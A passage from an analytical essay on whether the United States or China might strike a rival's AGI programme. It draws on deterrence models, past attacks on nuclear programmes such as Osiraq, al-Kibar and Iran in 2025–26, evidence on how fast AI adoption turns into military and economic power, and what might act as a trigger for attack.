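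In the first section's example, *s* was 40 per cent, *p* was 30 per cent and *L* was half of *N*. A 5 per cent risk of nuclear escalation was then enough to make war a bad choice. If *L* rises to 200 units to match *N*, the expected benefit of war doubles to 24 units while the expected losses stay at 15, so war becomes worthwhile. Only a nuclear risk above 9.5 per cent would deter it, or above 12 per cent if war had no direct cost.

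This table gives the nuclear risk needed for deterrence when *L* equals *N* and direct costs are negligible.

| Chance that the rival gains dominance (*p*) | Attack works 20% of the time | 40% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| 30% | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| 60% | 12% | 24% | 48% |

A full-scale war between the United States and China might well carry a nuclear risk above most of these figures, but a limited strike might not. Suppose a strike on data centres has a 20 per cent chance of preventing dominance but brings a direct loss of 2 units and a 2 per cent risk of nuclear war. With *p* at 30 per cent and *L* at 200 units, its expected benefit is 12 units and its expected loss is 6. Leaders who equated domination with nuclear destruction would then have a reason to attack, and they might infer from the history of limited attacks that the risk was that low.

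The second claim changes this result. If nuclear weapons still protected China after it lost the race, it would lose influence abroad but keep its sovereignty. Suppose this reduced *L* to 20 units. The same strike would then have an expected benefit of only 1.2 units, against the same expected loss of 6. In general, ignoring direct costs, deterrence requires *r* to be greater than *s* × *p* × *L*/*N*. A smaller nuclear risk is therefore enough to deter a state that is more confident its own arsenal will survive.

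The argument that nuclear weapons would deter an attack is strong for full-scale war, because *r* and *N* are both large. For a limited strike, it depends much more on whether the weaker state trusts its own second-strike forces. If that state came to believe, even wrongly, that an American AGI was about to disarm it, *p* and *L* would both rise.

Tests could settle some of this dispute. A navy could try to follow all of its own missile submarines for several months while their crews used decoys and changed their habits. If it regularly lost track of some of them, Fearon and Geist would be right about the present technology, whereas continuous tracking would be strong evidence for Pimpale's view. Engineers could also compare the cost of interceptors designed with AI with the cost of the missiles and decoys needed to defeat them. Governments would need to repeat such tests as AI improved,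 and would probably keep the results secret.

The value of *r* is harder to estimate, because no country has bombed a nuclear-armed rival's AI programme. The best evidence would be what governments say and practise in advance. If the United States declared that it might answer an attack on its largest data centres with nuclear weapons, and rehearsed that response, China would have reason to raise its estimate of *r*. Such declarations have limits, since Ukraine attacked Russia's bombers despite Russia's warning, and Russia did not carry it out.

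## What past strikes on weapons programmes show

The closest precedents for an attack on a rival's AGI programme are attacks on nuclear programmes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars already under way, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. These wartime attacks provide little evidence about whether a government would start a war to stop a rival. The strikes on Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025 and 2026 are more useful cases, because the attackers could have waited.

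### Single reactors in Iraq and Syria

Israel's leaders believed that the Osiraq reactor would give Saddam Hussein plutonium for nuclear bombs. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had the right to inspect it, but Israel was not reassured. After Israel bombed the reactor in June 1981, Menachem Begin, the prime minister, said that if Israel had stood by, "this country and this people would have been lost".

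Iraq was badly placed to retaliate. It had invaded Iran nine months earlier, shared no border with Israel and had no nuclear weapons. The bombing destroyed the reactor and killed eleven people, and Iraq did not strike back.

But Iraq remained interested in a bomb. During the Gulf War of 1991, American aircraft bombed many Iraqi nuclear facilities but left some untouched, partly because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed. Scholars still dispute whether the 1981 raid delayed Iraq's programme or drove Iraq to work harder in secret. According to a research summary from Harvard's Belfer Center, an attack can push a weapons programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security.

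In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. Israel had first asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush thought the mission would be easy but feared that bombing a country without warning or public justification "would create severe blowback". Syria had missiles that could reach Israeli cities, yet it did not retaliate. It bulldozed the site, and few foreign leaders condemned the raid. Israel did not admit responsibility until 2018, which made it easier for Syria to hold back.

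Fuhrmann points out that each country had one vital facility and neither was about to build a bomb. Both conditions favoured the attacker. Across the sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, peacetime strikes modestly delayed the target's programme, and wartime raids achieved less because many missed or relied on poor intelligence. The successful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when force is hardest to justify.

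### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran was a harder target. By October 2023 it could have produced enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. Iran also had a large arsenal of missiles and drones, and armed allies across the region. During the regional conflict that followed, Iranian officials threatened for the first time to build nuclear weapons if their enemies went too far.

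The article finds that Iran's closeness to a bomb probably discouraged American pressure at first. As Iran's missiles and allies proved weaker than expected in 2024, its leaders came to believe they had to protect the nuclear programme. Iran's closeness to a bomb gave Israel a reason to attack without giving Iran the means to deter Israel.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in. According to *Iran* (2025), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, Israel's main objectives were to dismantle the nuclear programme completely and bring about the collapse of the regime. Israel had achieved neither when a ceasefire took effect on 24 June. But the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three plants then known to be enriching uranium, as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran fired ballistic missiles at Israeli towns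 and cities. Middle East Eye reported at least 439 deaths in Iran and 28 in Israel.

Even the attackers were unsure how much time they had gained. A leaked American intelligence assessment, which Sacerdoti describes in *The Spectator*, suggested that Iran could recover within months, although an official stressed that it was preliminary and low-confidence. *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, published by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 2025, predicted more Israeli strikes and perhaps a longer war without a diplomatic solution.

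That war began on 28 February 2026, with American and Israeli attacks that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In his opening statement, President Trump promised that Iran would "never have a nuclear weapon" (The Conversation, *The Iran war has lessons to teach us about nuclear weapons*, 2026). The declared aims went further than in 2025 and included regime change. The strikes hit command centres, air defences, missile sites and airfields. Under Levy's definition, this was a preventive war only if stopping a future Iranian bomb was the primary cause, which is debatable.

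Iran's retaliation was much broader this time. It attacked Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest disruption to oil supplies on record. Several ceasefires broke down, and the crisis in the strait was still going on in early December.

Assessments of the result differ. The Jerusalem Post argues that the wars of 2025 and 2026 pushed back two existential threats to Israel by some years. Middle East Forum's *The Winners and Losers of the Iran Ceasefire Deal* concludes that the 2026 war did not significantly address the nuclear issue. A study by Schmitt, summarised in Small Wars Journal (2026), finds that the American strikes did immense damage but had none of the strategic effects Washington intended, because Iran's decentralised leadership adapted quickly to Khamenei's death. These judgements are partly compatible, since bombing can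 set back a country's factories without changing what its government wants.

The strikes on Iran reduced its ability to enrich uranium, but they also reduced what other countries know about its programme. The IAEA put Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at 440.9 kilograms, which could be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Inspectors have not been able to verify the stock since June 2025. They had planned to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that they still do not know exactly where the plant is. Iran says it will not discuss inspections while the United States threatens to attack again.

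### Attacks that governments considered and rejected

Fuhrmann describes seven pairs of countries in which one seriously considered attacking the other's nuclear facilities before the target had nuclear weapons, but held back. In one case, India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant but called it off at the last minute. India never attacked, partly because it feared international condemnation.

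The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb, and his officials discussed options that ranged from Taiwanese saboteurs to tactical nuclear weapons. In July 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about action against the programme, but he was not interested. President Johnson's advisers decided in September 1964 that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the next month. Fuhrmann attributes American restraint partly to the expected military costs.

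In 1969, after deadly clashes on the Chinese border, the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing China's nuclear facilities. China already had a small nuclear arsenal, although few of its weapons could have reached Soviet cities. Soviet diplomats asked how the United States would react to a strike and learned that it was opposed. In September the Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met in Beijing, and border talks followed. China's arsenal, American opposition or the talks might explain why the Soviet Union didn't attack, and Soviet leaders may have been threatening a strike mainly to make China negotiate. The case is therefore consistent with nuclear deterrence but cannot show that deterrence was decisive.

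The United States came close to attacking North Korea in 1994, after the IAEA found irregularities at its nuclear plants. William Perry, then secretary of defence, later wrote of the North's nuclear programme that officials "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". A war would probably have caused severe harm, because North Korean artillery could shell Seoul, the South Korean capital. A visit to Pyongyang by the former president Jimmy Carter led to a deal under which North Korea would receive two power reactors and stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The deal later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

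The United States chose not to attack the Chinese and North Korean nuclear programmes, and both countries acquired nuclear weapons. But neither then used them to subjugate the United States or its allies, so American leaders avoided a war without suffering the worst outcome they feared. Leaders facing a rival's AGI might take some comfort from this, unless they believed that AGI would be far more useful for domination than nuclear weapons.

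### Which programmes attract attacks

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) studied every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities. Their main analysis covers targets without nuclear weapons. They found that a state was more likely to attack or consider it if it had a history of violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests differed.

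In Fuhrmann and Kreps's reported model, the coefficient for past violent conflict is 2.845 with a standard error of 1.006, significant at the 1 per cent level. Fox and colleagues (2020) got the same figures when they reran the analysis with the original data and code. This confirms the calculation but does not test the result on new cases.

Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred attacks. This is a problem for the argument that fear of retaliation prevents war. In an earlier version of the paper, they wrote that states will accept substantial harm if they think a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten their security.

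This seems to contradict Fuhrmann's own account of why the United States did not attack China and North Korea. The data set includes attacks that leaders only considered, which may be part of the explanation. Fear of retaliation might do little to stop officials from drawing up plans, but much more to stop a president from approving them.

The states best able to retaliate may also be the ones that frighten their rivals most. Suppose governments attack 20 per cent of alarming programmes in weak states, 10 per cent of those in strong states, and no programmes that aren't alarming. If half the programmes in weak states and all of those in strong states are alarming, governments attack 10 per cent of programmes in each group. The ability to retaliate then appears to have no effect, even though it halves the chance that an alarming programme is attacked. Researchers can correct for this statistically,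 but only as well as they can measure how threatened leaders felt.

Later studies have reached mixed findings on whether the ability to build a bomb protects a country that has not yet built one. The article on Iran reports that Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found such countries less likely to become targets in disputes, while Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found that they faced a greater risk of preventive pressure. Fuhrmann's later theory says the ability can deter when a country can make bomb material, has a lot at stake and is not clearly seeking a weapon. Iran arguably met all three conditions, but two nuclear-armed states still attacked it.

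### What this implies for AGI

The case for restraint relies on a contrast between the countries that suffered attacks and the two main AGI rivals.

| Target | Nuclear weapons? | Main retaliation to fear | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, 1963–64 | No | War with a very large army | The United States held back |
| China, 1969 | A small arsenal | Nuclear use or a long border war | The Soviet Union held back |
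| Iraq, 1981 | No | Little | Israel attacked |
| North Korea, 1994 | None confirmed | Artillery fire on Seoul | The United States held back |
| Syria, 2007 | No | Missiles on Israeli cities | Israel attacked |
| Iran, June 2025 | No | Missiles on Israel and American bases | Israel and the United States attacked |
| Iran, 2026 | No | Missiles, and a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz | The United States and Israel attacked |

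None of the countries that Israel and the United States attacked could retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the attackers could treat the chance of nuclear escalation (*r* in the first section's inequality) as close to zero. The United States and China could not do so with each other. In 1964 and 1994, fear of conventional war apparently helped keep the United States from attacking much weaker countries. Attacking a nuclear-armed great power would risk both conventional and nuclear war.

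Some exceptions are not in the table. Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear plant in 1991, and Ukraine struck Russia's bombers, but both attackers were already at war.

Iran's experience also suggests that one attack may not be enough. Ray Takeyh (2026), in *The End of Nuclear Diplomacy*, reports that Israeli policymakers speak of "mowing the grass", meaning repeated strikes that gain time without solving the problem. Such a policy is feasible only if the attacker can bear the retaliation each time. Every further strike on a nuclear-armed rival would add to the risk of nuclear war.

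However, a short delay might be more useful in an AI race. A state six months behind might catch up if a single strike stopped its rival for that long. Israel gained no such benefit from delaying Iran, because it was not racing Iran to build a first bomb. Unless the trailing state needs to stop its rival for years, therefore, the limited results of past strikes do not weaken the case for attacking.

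An attacker would also have to consider that a strike could drive the programme into hiding. In *Better-Than-Nothing Deals*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Erin Dumbacher argues that the war on Iran could encourage other countries to conceal nuclear work instead of accepting inspections. A bombed AI developer might likewise split its computers between secret sites and stop publishing research. The attacker would then know less about its rival's progress when deciding whether to strike again.

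### Why the comparison may mislead

There are few past cases to learn from, especially where both countries had nuclear weapons. The main examples are the American debate between 1945 and 1953 about attacking the Soviet programme, though the Soviet Union had no bomb for part of that period, and the Soviet threat to attack China's programme in 1969. Even if each case had a 50 per cent chance of ending in an attack, there would have been a 25 per cent chance that neither did.

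Nuclear-armed states may also have escaped attack because there was less left to prevent. Destroying a reactor can keep a country from getting its first bomb, but does much less once the country has an arsenal. Rivals therefore start to fear retaliation at about the same time as they lose this motive to attack, so it is hard to tell from past cases how much each mattered. In an AGI race, the United States and China would both have reason to fear retaliation, since both already have nuclear weapons, but each would still have a motive to stop the other from reaching AGI.

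Most governments that considered such strikes also had less to lose than one that expected permanent subjugation. A Chinese bomb in 1964 or a North Korean one in 1994 threatened American influence and allies, but not the survival of the United States as an independent country. Israel is the exception, since Begin described Iraq's reactor as a threat to the nation's existence. He chose to attack, but Iraq could do little in return. In no case in the table did a government face both a threat to its survival and a target that could destroy its cities, which is the combination that worries pessimists about AGI.

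Fuhrmann thinks worst-case fears about nuclear proliferation have been exaggerated. He cites a study of more than 200 military threats between 1918 and 2001, which found that states with nuclear weapons were no better than others at forcing an adversary to give in. Worst-case fears still led Israel and the United States to attack weapons programmes. If leaders can overestimate what a rival could do with a bomb, they could do the same with AGI.

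The war on Iran might also change leaders' expectations. A president who thinks the war gained Israel several safe years might raise their estimate of *s*, the chance that force works. The missing uranium, the blocked strait and the $48.3 billion that the American military had spent by November 2026 might lead another president to lower *s* and raise *C*, the direct cost. The Republican Party lost control of Congress that month, and many observers partly blamed the war, so future presidents also have a political reason for caution.

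China's leaders could instead conclude that they should put less trust in American promises of restraint over AGI, because the United States attacked Iran in February while negotiating with it. Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* (2026) argues that the decision to attack may have weakened America's ability to deter great-power rivals, and that this damage came before the June agreement to end the war. Neither effect would make it safe to attack the United States, but a government that expected Washington to use force against rivals would have more to fear from American dominance, which raises *L*.

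### AI contenders without nuclear weapons

The historical record is least reassuring for countries that have valuable AI programmes or infrastructure but no nuclear weapons. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips. None of the three has a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Dumbacher mentions that Iranian drones have already struck data centres in the Emirates. Iran was retaliating in a wider war rather than trying to win an AI race, but the attacks show that data centres are easy to hit.

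Japan, South Korea, Canada and Germany also lack nuclear weapons, but the United States has promised to defend them. A rival considering a strike on a data centre in one of these countries would have to judge whether the United States would risk nuclear war over it. Fuhrmann considers attacks on allies exceedingly unlikely, which suggests that these countries have little to fear from the United States itself. Every strike in his survey on a country without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy. By that measure, the Gulf monarchies seem more likely to be attacked than Canada or Japan, although a country in a violent dispute with its neighbour could be at risk under any form of government.

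The nuclear powers are also partly exposed, because some of their AI infrastructure is in other countries. If an American company trained its best model in the Emirates, China could attack the project without bombing American territory. The attack would still hit American property and might kill Americans, so Washington might retaliate, but the threat of nuclear retaliation would be less credible than if China attacked Texas. Keeping the most important data centres at home would remove this exposure.

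Countries without that protection might respond by seeking nuclear weapons. Jennifer Kavanagh of the think tank Defense Priorities argues that a war meant to prevent proliferation will probably accelerate it. An AI contender that did so could, like Iran, invite the attack it feared, because it would be vulnerable until its weapons were ready. A defence agreement with a nuclear power, or a share in that power's AI programme, would protect it sooner.

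## How quickly AI advances become national power

Whether a delay of a few months is worth a war depends partly on how long a state needs to turn a new AI model into economic and military strength. The leading state has to spread AI through its economy and armed forces before it gains much power, and its rivals may acquire the technology in the meantime. If spreading it at home takes years and rivals follow within months, a state that loses the race to AGI has little reason to attack, because it can catch up before the winner gains a decisive advantage.

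### From a capable model to usable power

A state first needs enough computers to run the model, because an army or a national industry might need millions of copies working at once. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States has more than five million chips dedicated to AI. In a day, these chips could write several times as much text as all the books in history contain. But nobody had yet used output on that scale to change the foundations of a nation's power, either because the models were not capable enough or because people did not know how to use them.

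Organisations also have to change. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that the military impact of AI depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. He compared a force that cannot absorb it to a guest at a feast who cannot open their mouth.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon imagines an AGI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. People would still have to build factories, set up production and make "a thousand tiny policy decisions". The armed forces would face thousands more decisions about how to train and fight with the drones. The people and departments involved would have different goals and different information, and Fearon thinks greater intelligence cannot remove these limits on collective decisions. He suggests that the largest military gains may go to the state that uses AGI to make its defence industry far more efficient,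 which would depend more on its government and society than on the AGI.

Invented figures show why speeding up one step is not enough. Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years.

| Step | Without AGI | Design ten times faster | Other steps also twice as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Design | 3 years | 0.3 years | 0.3 years |
| Factories and production | 3 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| Testing | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
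| Training and doctrine | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| Total | 10 years | 7.3 years | 3.8 years |

Computer scientists call this effect Amdahl's law. Anthropic has encountered it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Its AI model, Claude, writes code so quickly that human review has become the main constraint.

Some capabilities avoid most of these steps. A cyberweapon needs no factory, and the military analyst Paul Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that cyberwarfare would probably see the fastest adoption of AI. Armies can also add software to weapons they already have. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology*, reports that AI tools helped the Israeli military raise the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Israel already had the aircraft and bombs to strike them. Adoption was rapid,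 but outsiders cannot tell how much military advantage it brought because they do not know how accurate the tools were.

### Why adoption may matter more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, bring the most power to the countries that spread them most widely across their economies. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the chemical industry, but the United States had more engineers who could bring new machine tools into many industries. In Ding's account, this wide use of machine tools did more for American economic power than leading one advanced industry did for Germany.

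Wellisz (2024), reviewing Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, concludes that no country can monopolise a technology like AI. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy, because its computer scientists work in a wider range of industries. If he is right, China would gain little by bombing the laboratory that reached AGI first, because most American power would come from thousands of firms and their engineers.

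Ding's theory may fit AGI less well than it fits electricity. Factories had to wait for people to learn electrical engineering, whereas an AGI could do much of the engineering itself. His evidence also concerns the rise of great powers over decades, but a military advantage lasting a few months could matter in a crisis even if it didn't affect which economy was larger in the long run.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish four stages in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025): developing a capability, building products with it, early use, and the adaptation of organisations and laws. In slides of the same title, based on the paper, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold over decades and compares them to the electrification of factories. Many factory owners first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. They gained much more when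 they rebuilt their factories around many small motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that giving people access to a technology does not mean they will use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users were using them on any given day. Users still have to learn what a new model is good for. They also doubt that self-improving AI would remove the obstacles, since most of these lie outside the AI system, but concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself. In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor again argued that building products, reorganising work and meeting regulations would slow AI's effect on jobs.

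*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, argues instead that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not cautious hospitals and courts, and that the most important adopters will be AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own models, so they could speed up research long before most of the economy changed.

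Sullivan finds armed forces much less cautious than civilian institutions. They compete with dangerous rivals, pass the cost of failed projects to taxpayers and keep many of their mistakes secret. The Pentagon's AI strategy says that "speed wins" and that exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI could lose funding. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that military AI needs a separate analysis. This makes their argument less reassuring about war, because the exception covers the organisations that would fight it.

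An army can spend quickly on AI without fighting better. Scharre told Rodriguez that AI accounted for about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, and that the real competition was over which armed forces could adopt it successfully. Secrecy also makes it harder for an army to discover that a new system does not work. A rival that saw the purchases but not the failures might overestimate how much power the army had gained.

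### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier of AI since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index. Over that period, Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, and the gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Reports during 2026 disagreed about whether the gap between American and Chinese AI models was closing. According to Stanford University's AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), it had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily put it at about 3 per cent, although the Chinese state owns the newspaper (*China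 narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

The percentages come from different tests, so they do not form a single trend. They can also make a gap look smaller than it is. If one model answers 97 per cent of questions correctly and another 94 per cent, their scores differ by about 3 per cent, but the second makes twice as many errors. Measuring the gap in months is more useful for judging how long a monopoly might last, though these figures still leave out unreleased models.

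Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it easier to stay close behind the leader. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average. A country that lost the race could therefore get a model close to the winner's public ones without stealing it, if it had enough computers to run the model and developers kept publishing open weights.

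The speed of adoption could matter more than reaching AGI first, as an example with invented timings shows. Suppose the United States reaches AGI and needs 36 months to turn it into new military forces, and China reaches AGI seven months after the United States does. If China also needs 36 months, its new forces arrive seven months after the American ones. The American lead shrinks to one month if China needs only 30 months, and grows to 19 if China needs 48. China could therefore narrow the gap by adopting AGI faster, without attacking anyone.

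Fast following lowers the expected gain from attack because a state that loses the race may be able to catch up. In the first section's example, leaders saw a 30 per cent chance that the rival would gain dominance. Suppose half of that chance came from cases in which the rival would need to stay ahead for several years. If fast following rules out those cases, *p* falls to 15 per cent and the expected benefit of war falls from 12 units to 6, against an expected loss of 15. Even sabotage would bring a net gain of only 1 unit.

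A short lead could still be valuable. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a disputed territory held by Armenians. A state with a temporary lead in AI might win a similar local war, but this would harm its rival much less than permanent subjugation would.

### Whether AI could compound a lead

A rival that stays seven months behind can still fall further behind in capability if AI progress accelerates. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lag means a gap of about 8 points. If progress were five times faster, the same lag would mean a gap of about 41 points, or almost three years of progress at the recent pace. The leader might then be able to do things that its rival could not yet understand or counter.

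AI is already doing much more of the work of building AI. By mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic put into production, according to the news site The Decoder, up from a low share before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of published research. They succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve fifteen months later. Anthropic also cites a finding by METR, an organisation that measures how well AI systems complete long tasks, that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could then measure.

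AI has progressed very fast in mathematics, where computers can check many of the results. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that a single model could already solve some kinds of advanced mathematical problem, and that rapid advances had so far come mostly on problems with clear right and wrong answers. Proofs do not require factories or field trials, so this progress does not show how quickly a state could produce new weapons. But similar progress in weapons design or AI research could give the leading state a large advantage.

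Rendall and colleagues cite William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that if companies keep scaling up AI, the world will likely make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Rivals would then have to adapt in months to changes that once took years.

Faster coding does not speed up all parts of AI research equally. Anthropic's engineers shipped an average of eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but The Decoder calls the real productivity gain unclear. If coding took half the time needed to develop a model, making it eight times faster would make the whole process only about 1.8 times faster. Researchers still need computing power for experiments and have to decide which ideas to pursue.

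Anthropic said in mid-2026 that AI could not yet design its own successor without people, according to The Decoder. In August, Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. This evidence suggests that AI is speeding up research but cannot yet advance it alone.

Early figures for the wider economy were much more modest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours, and it raised labour productivity by less than 1 percentage point. The AI Futures Project, which quotes this passage, replies that hours of use are a poor measure of a technology's importance, and expects them to rise quickly anyway. Spending on AI has risen, and Epoch AI described the acceleration in AI companies'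 revenue during 2026 as "simply astonishing", but revenue doesn't measure how much more customers produce with AI.

The 2024 figures are some evidence that a lead in AI models doesn't quickly bring economic dominance, although they predate much stronger models. They are weaker evidence against a sudden military advantage, because a system that could break into a rival's command network might have no visible effect on productivity before someone used it.

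### When fast diffusion tempts the leader

Fast diffusion reassures a state that has fallen behind, but it can alarm the leader. A government with a seven-month lead might see it as a brief chance to disable its rival's AI programme. This is a serious objection because RAND found that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. How tempted the leader is to attack depends on how quickly it can turn AGI into usable power.

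| | Rival follows within months | Rival falls years behind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader needs years to gain usable power | Neither state gains much by attacking | The rival is worried but has time for other remedies |
| Leader gains usable power within months | The leader may attack before its monopoly ends | The rival may attack before the leader becomes too strong |

In the earlier example, the United States needed 36 months to build new forces and China was seven months behind, so the United States would lose its monopoly on AGI 29 months before those forces were ready. To save the monopoly, it would have to attack with its existing forces while China's nuclear deterrent still worked. The United States would be much more tempted to attack if AGI gave it an immediate advantage, for example by finding China's mobile missile launchers in satellite images the country already had.

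Fast diffusion also makes a monopoly harder to preserve. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American AI companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Destroying one or two of the Chinese companies would not stop the others, and no attack could recall an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The United States could attack the large data centres that Chinese developers need, but that would mean bombing many sites in a nuclear-armed country. It might prefer to tighten export controls on chips.

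### Signs that power is shifting too fast

A rival is in danger when the leader can deploy a new capability before the rival can counter it. Suppose the United States needs 12 months to deploy a system for tracking China's mobile launchers. China learns of the project after 3 months and then needs 18 more to build decoys and disperse its launchers. China would be vulnerable for 9 months, no matter how slowly AI spread through the rest of either economy. If the American system took 24 months, China's defences would be ready first.

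Defence ministries could measure parts of this directly by recording how long they take to get from an approved design to a working unit with trained crews, and how long their opponents take to respond. Exercises would be more informative if the opposing side had time to adapt, since a system that works only against an unprepared enemy may give a very short advantage. If American deployment times fell from years to months and the time China needed for countermeasures did not fall similarly, that would be a strong warning sign.

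The progress that results from using AI in AI research is a more useful measure than the share of the work AI does. Laboratories could report how much less computing power they need each year to reach the same performance. If that rate rose sharply while Chinese models fell further behind American ones, it would suggest that the leader's advantage was compounding. If the lag stayed at a few months and Chinese laboratories were speeding up too, China would have more reason to keep competing than to attack.

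Industrial statistics, such as the time needed to build a new weapons factory, the cost of each missile or drone, and manufacturing output per hour, would show whether faster research was changing what a country could produce. A sharp improvement in all three in only one country would be more alarming than new AI benchmark records. Cyberweapons need little manufacturing, so governments would have to rely on tests against realistic copies of their own command networks, repeated whenever a much stronger model appeared.

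## Whether there would be a visible moment to attack

A government could follow all of these measurements and still not know when to attack. It would need a trigger, an observable event that convinces leaders they must act now or lose the chance. Without one, waiting a few more months usually looks sensible, since more evidence will come in and an attack will still be possible.

Using the first section's figures, attacking brings a net gain of 1 unit if leaders see a 40 per cent chance of the rival's dominance. Suppose they expect to learn more within a year, before the rival could become dominant, and are equally likely to raise their estimate to 80 per cent or lower it to zero. If they wait, they will attack only if the estimate rises, for a net gain of 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 − 15 = 17 units. Waiting therefore brings an average gain of 8.5 units over both cases, compared with 1 unit from attacking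 now. It remains the better choice unless the delay would cut an attack's chance of success from 40 per cent to about 21 per cent or less.

A trigger warns leaders that a drop like that is coming and gives them a justification to show their generals, their allies and the public. President Bush had none when Israel asked him to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007, and he refused.

### Deadlines in nuclear programmes

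Israel's attack on Iraq's Osiraq reactor shows how a step in a nuclear programme can set a deadline for attacking it. Israel expected the reactor to start operating in the summer of 1981. Bombing it after that might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad, and Menachem Begin's government said that no Israeli government could have ordered such an attack. Israel struck on 7 June, before the reactor started. Begin also faced an election three weeks later and feared that the opposition would not order the raid if it won. A leader worried about AGI could face a similar political deadline, whatever the rival's laboratories were doing.

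AI development has steps that resemble those of a nuclear programme, but they are harder to see or to interpret.

| Nuclear step | What outsiders can detect | Nearest step in AI | Why it is less clear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building a reactor or enrichment plant | A large, distinctive site | Building a large data centre | Ordinary customers use the same kind of site |
| Fuelling and starting a reactor | Fuel deliveries, then heat and steam | Starting a training run | The site may look the same from outside, and the developer can restart the run after an attack |
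| Enriching uranium to weapons grade | A percentage that inspectors can measure | Reaching a high benchmark score | No score marks AGI, and developers can keep results private |
| Testing a bomb | An explosion that seismometers record | Releasing a model | The developer may have used it for months, or may never release it |

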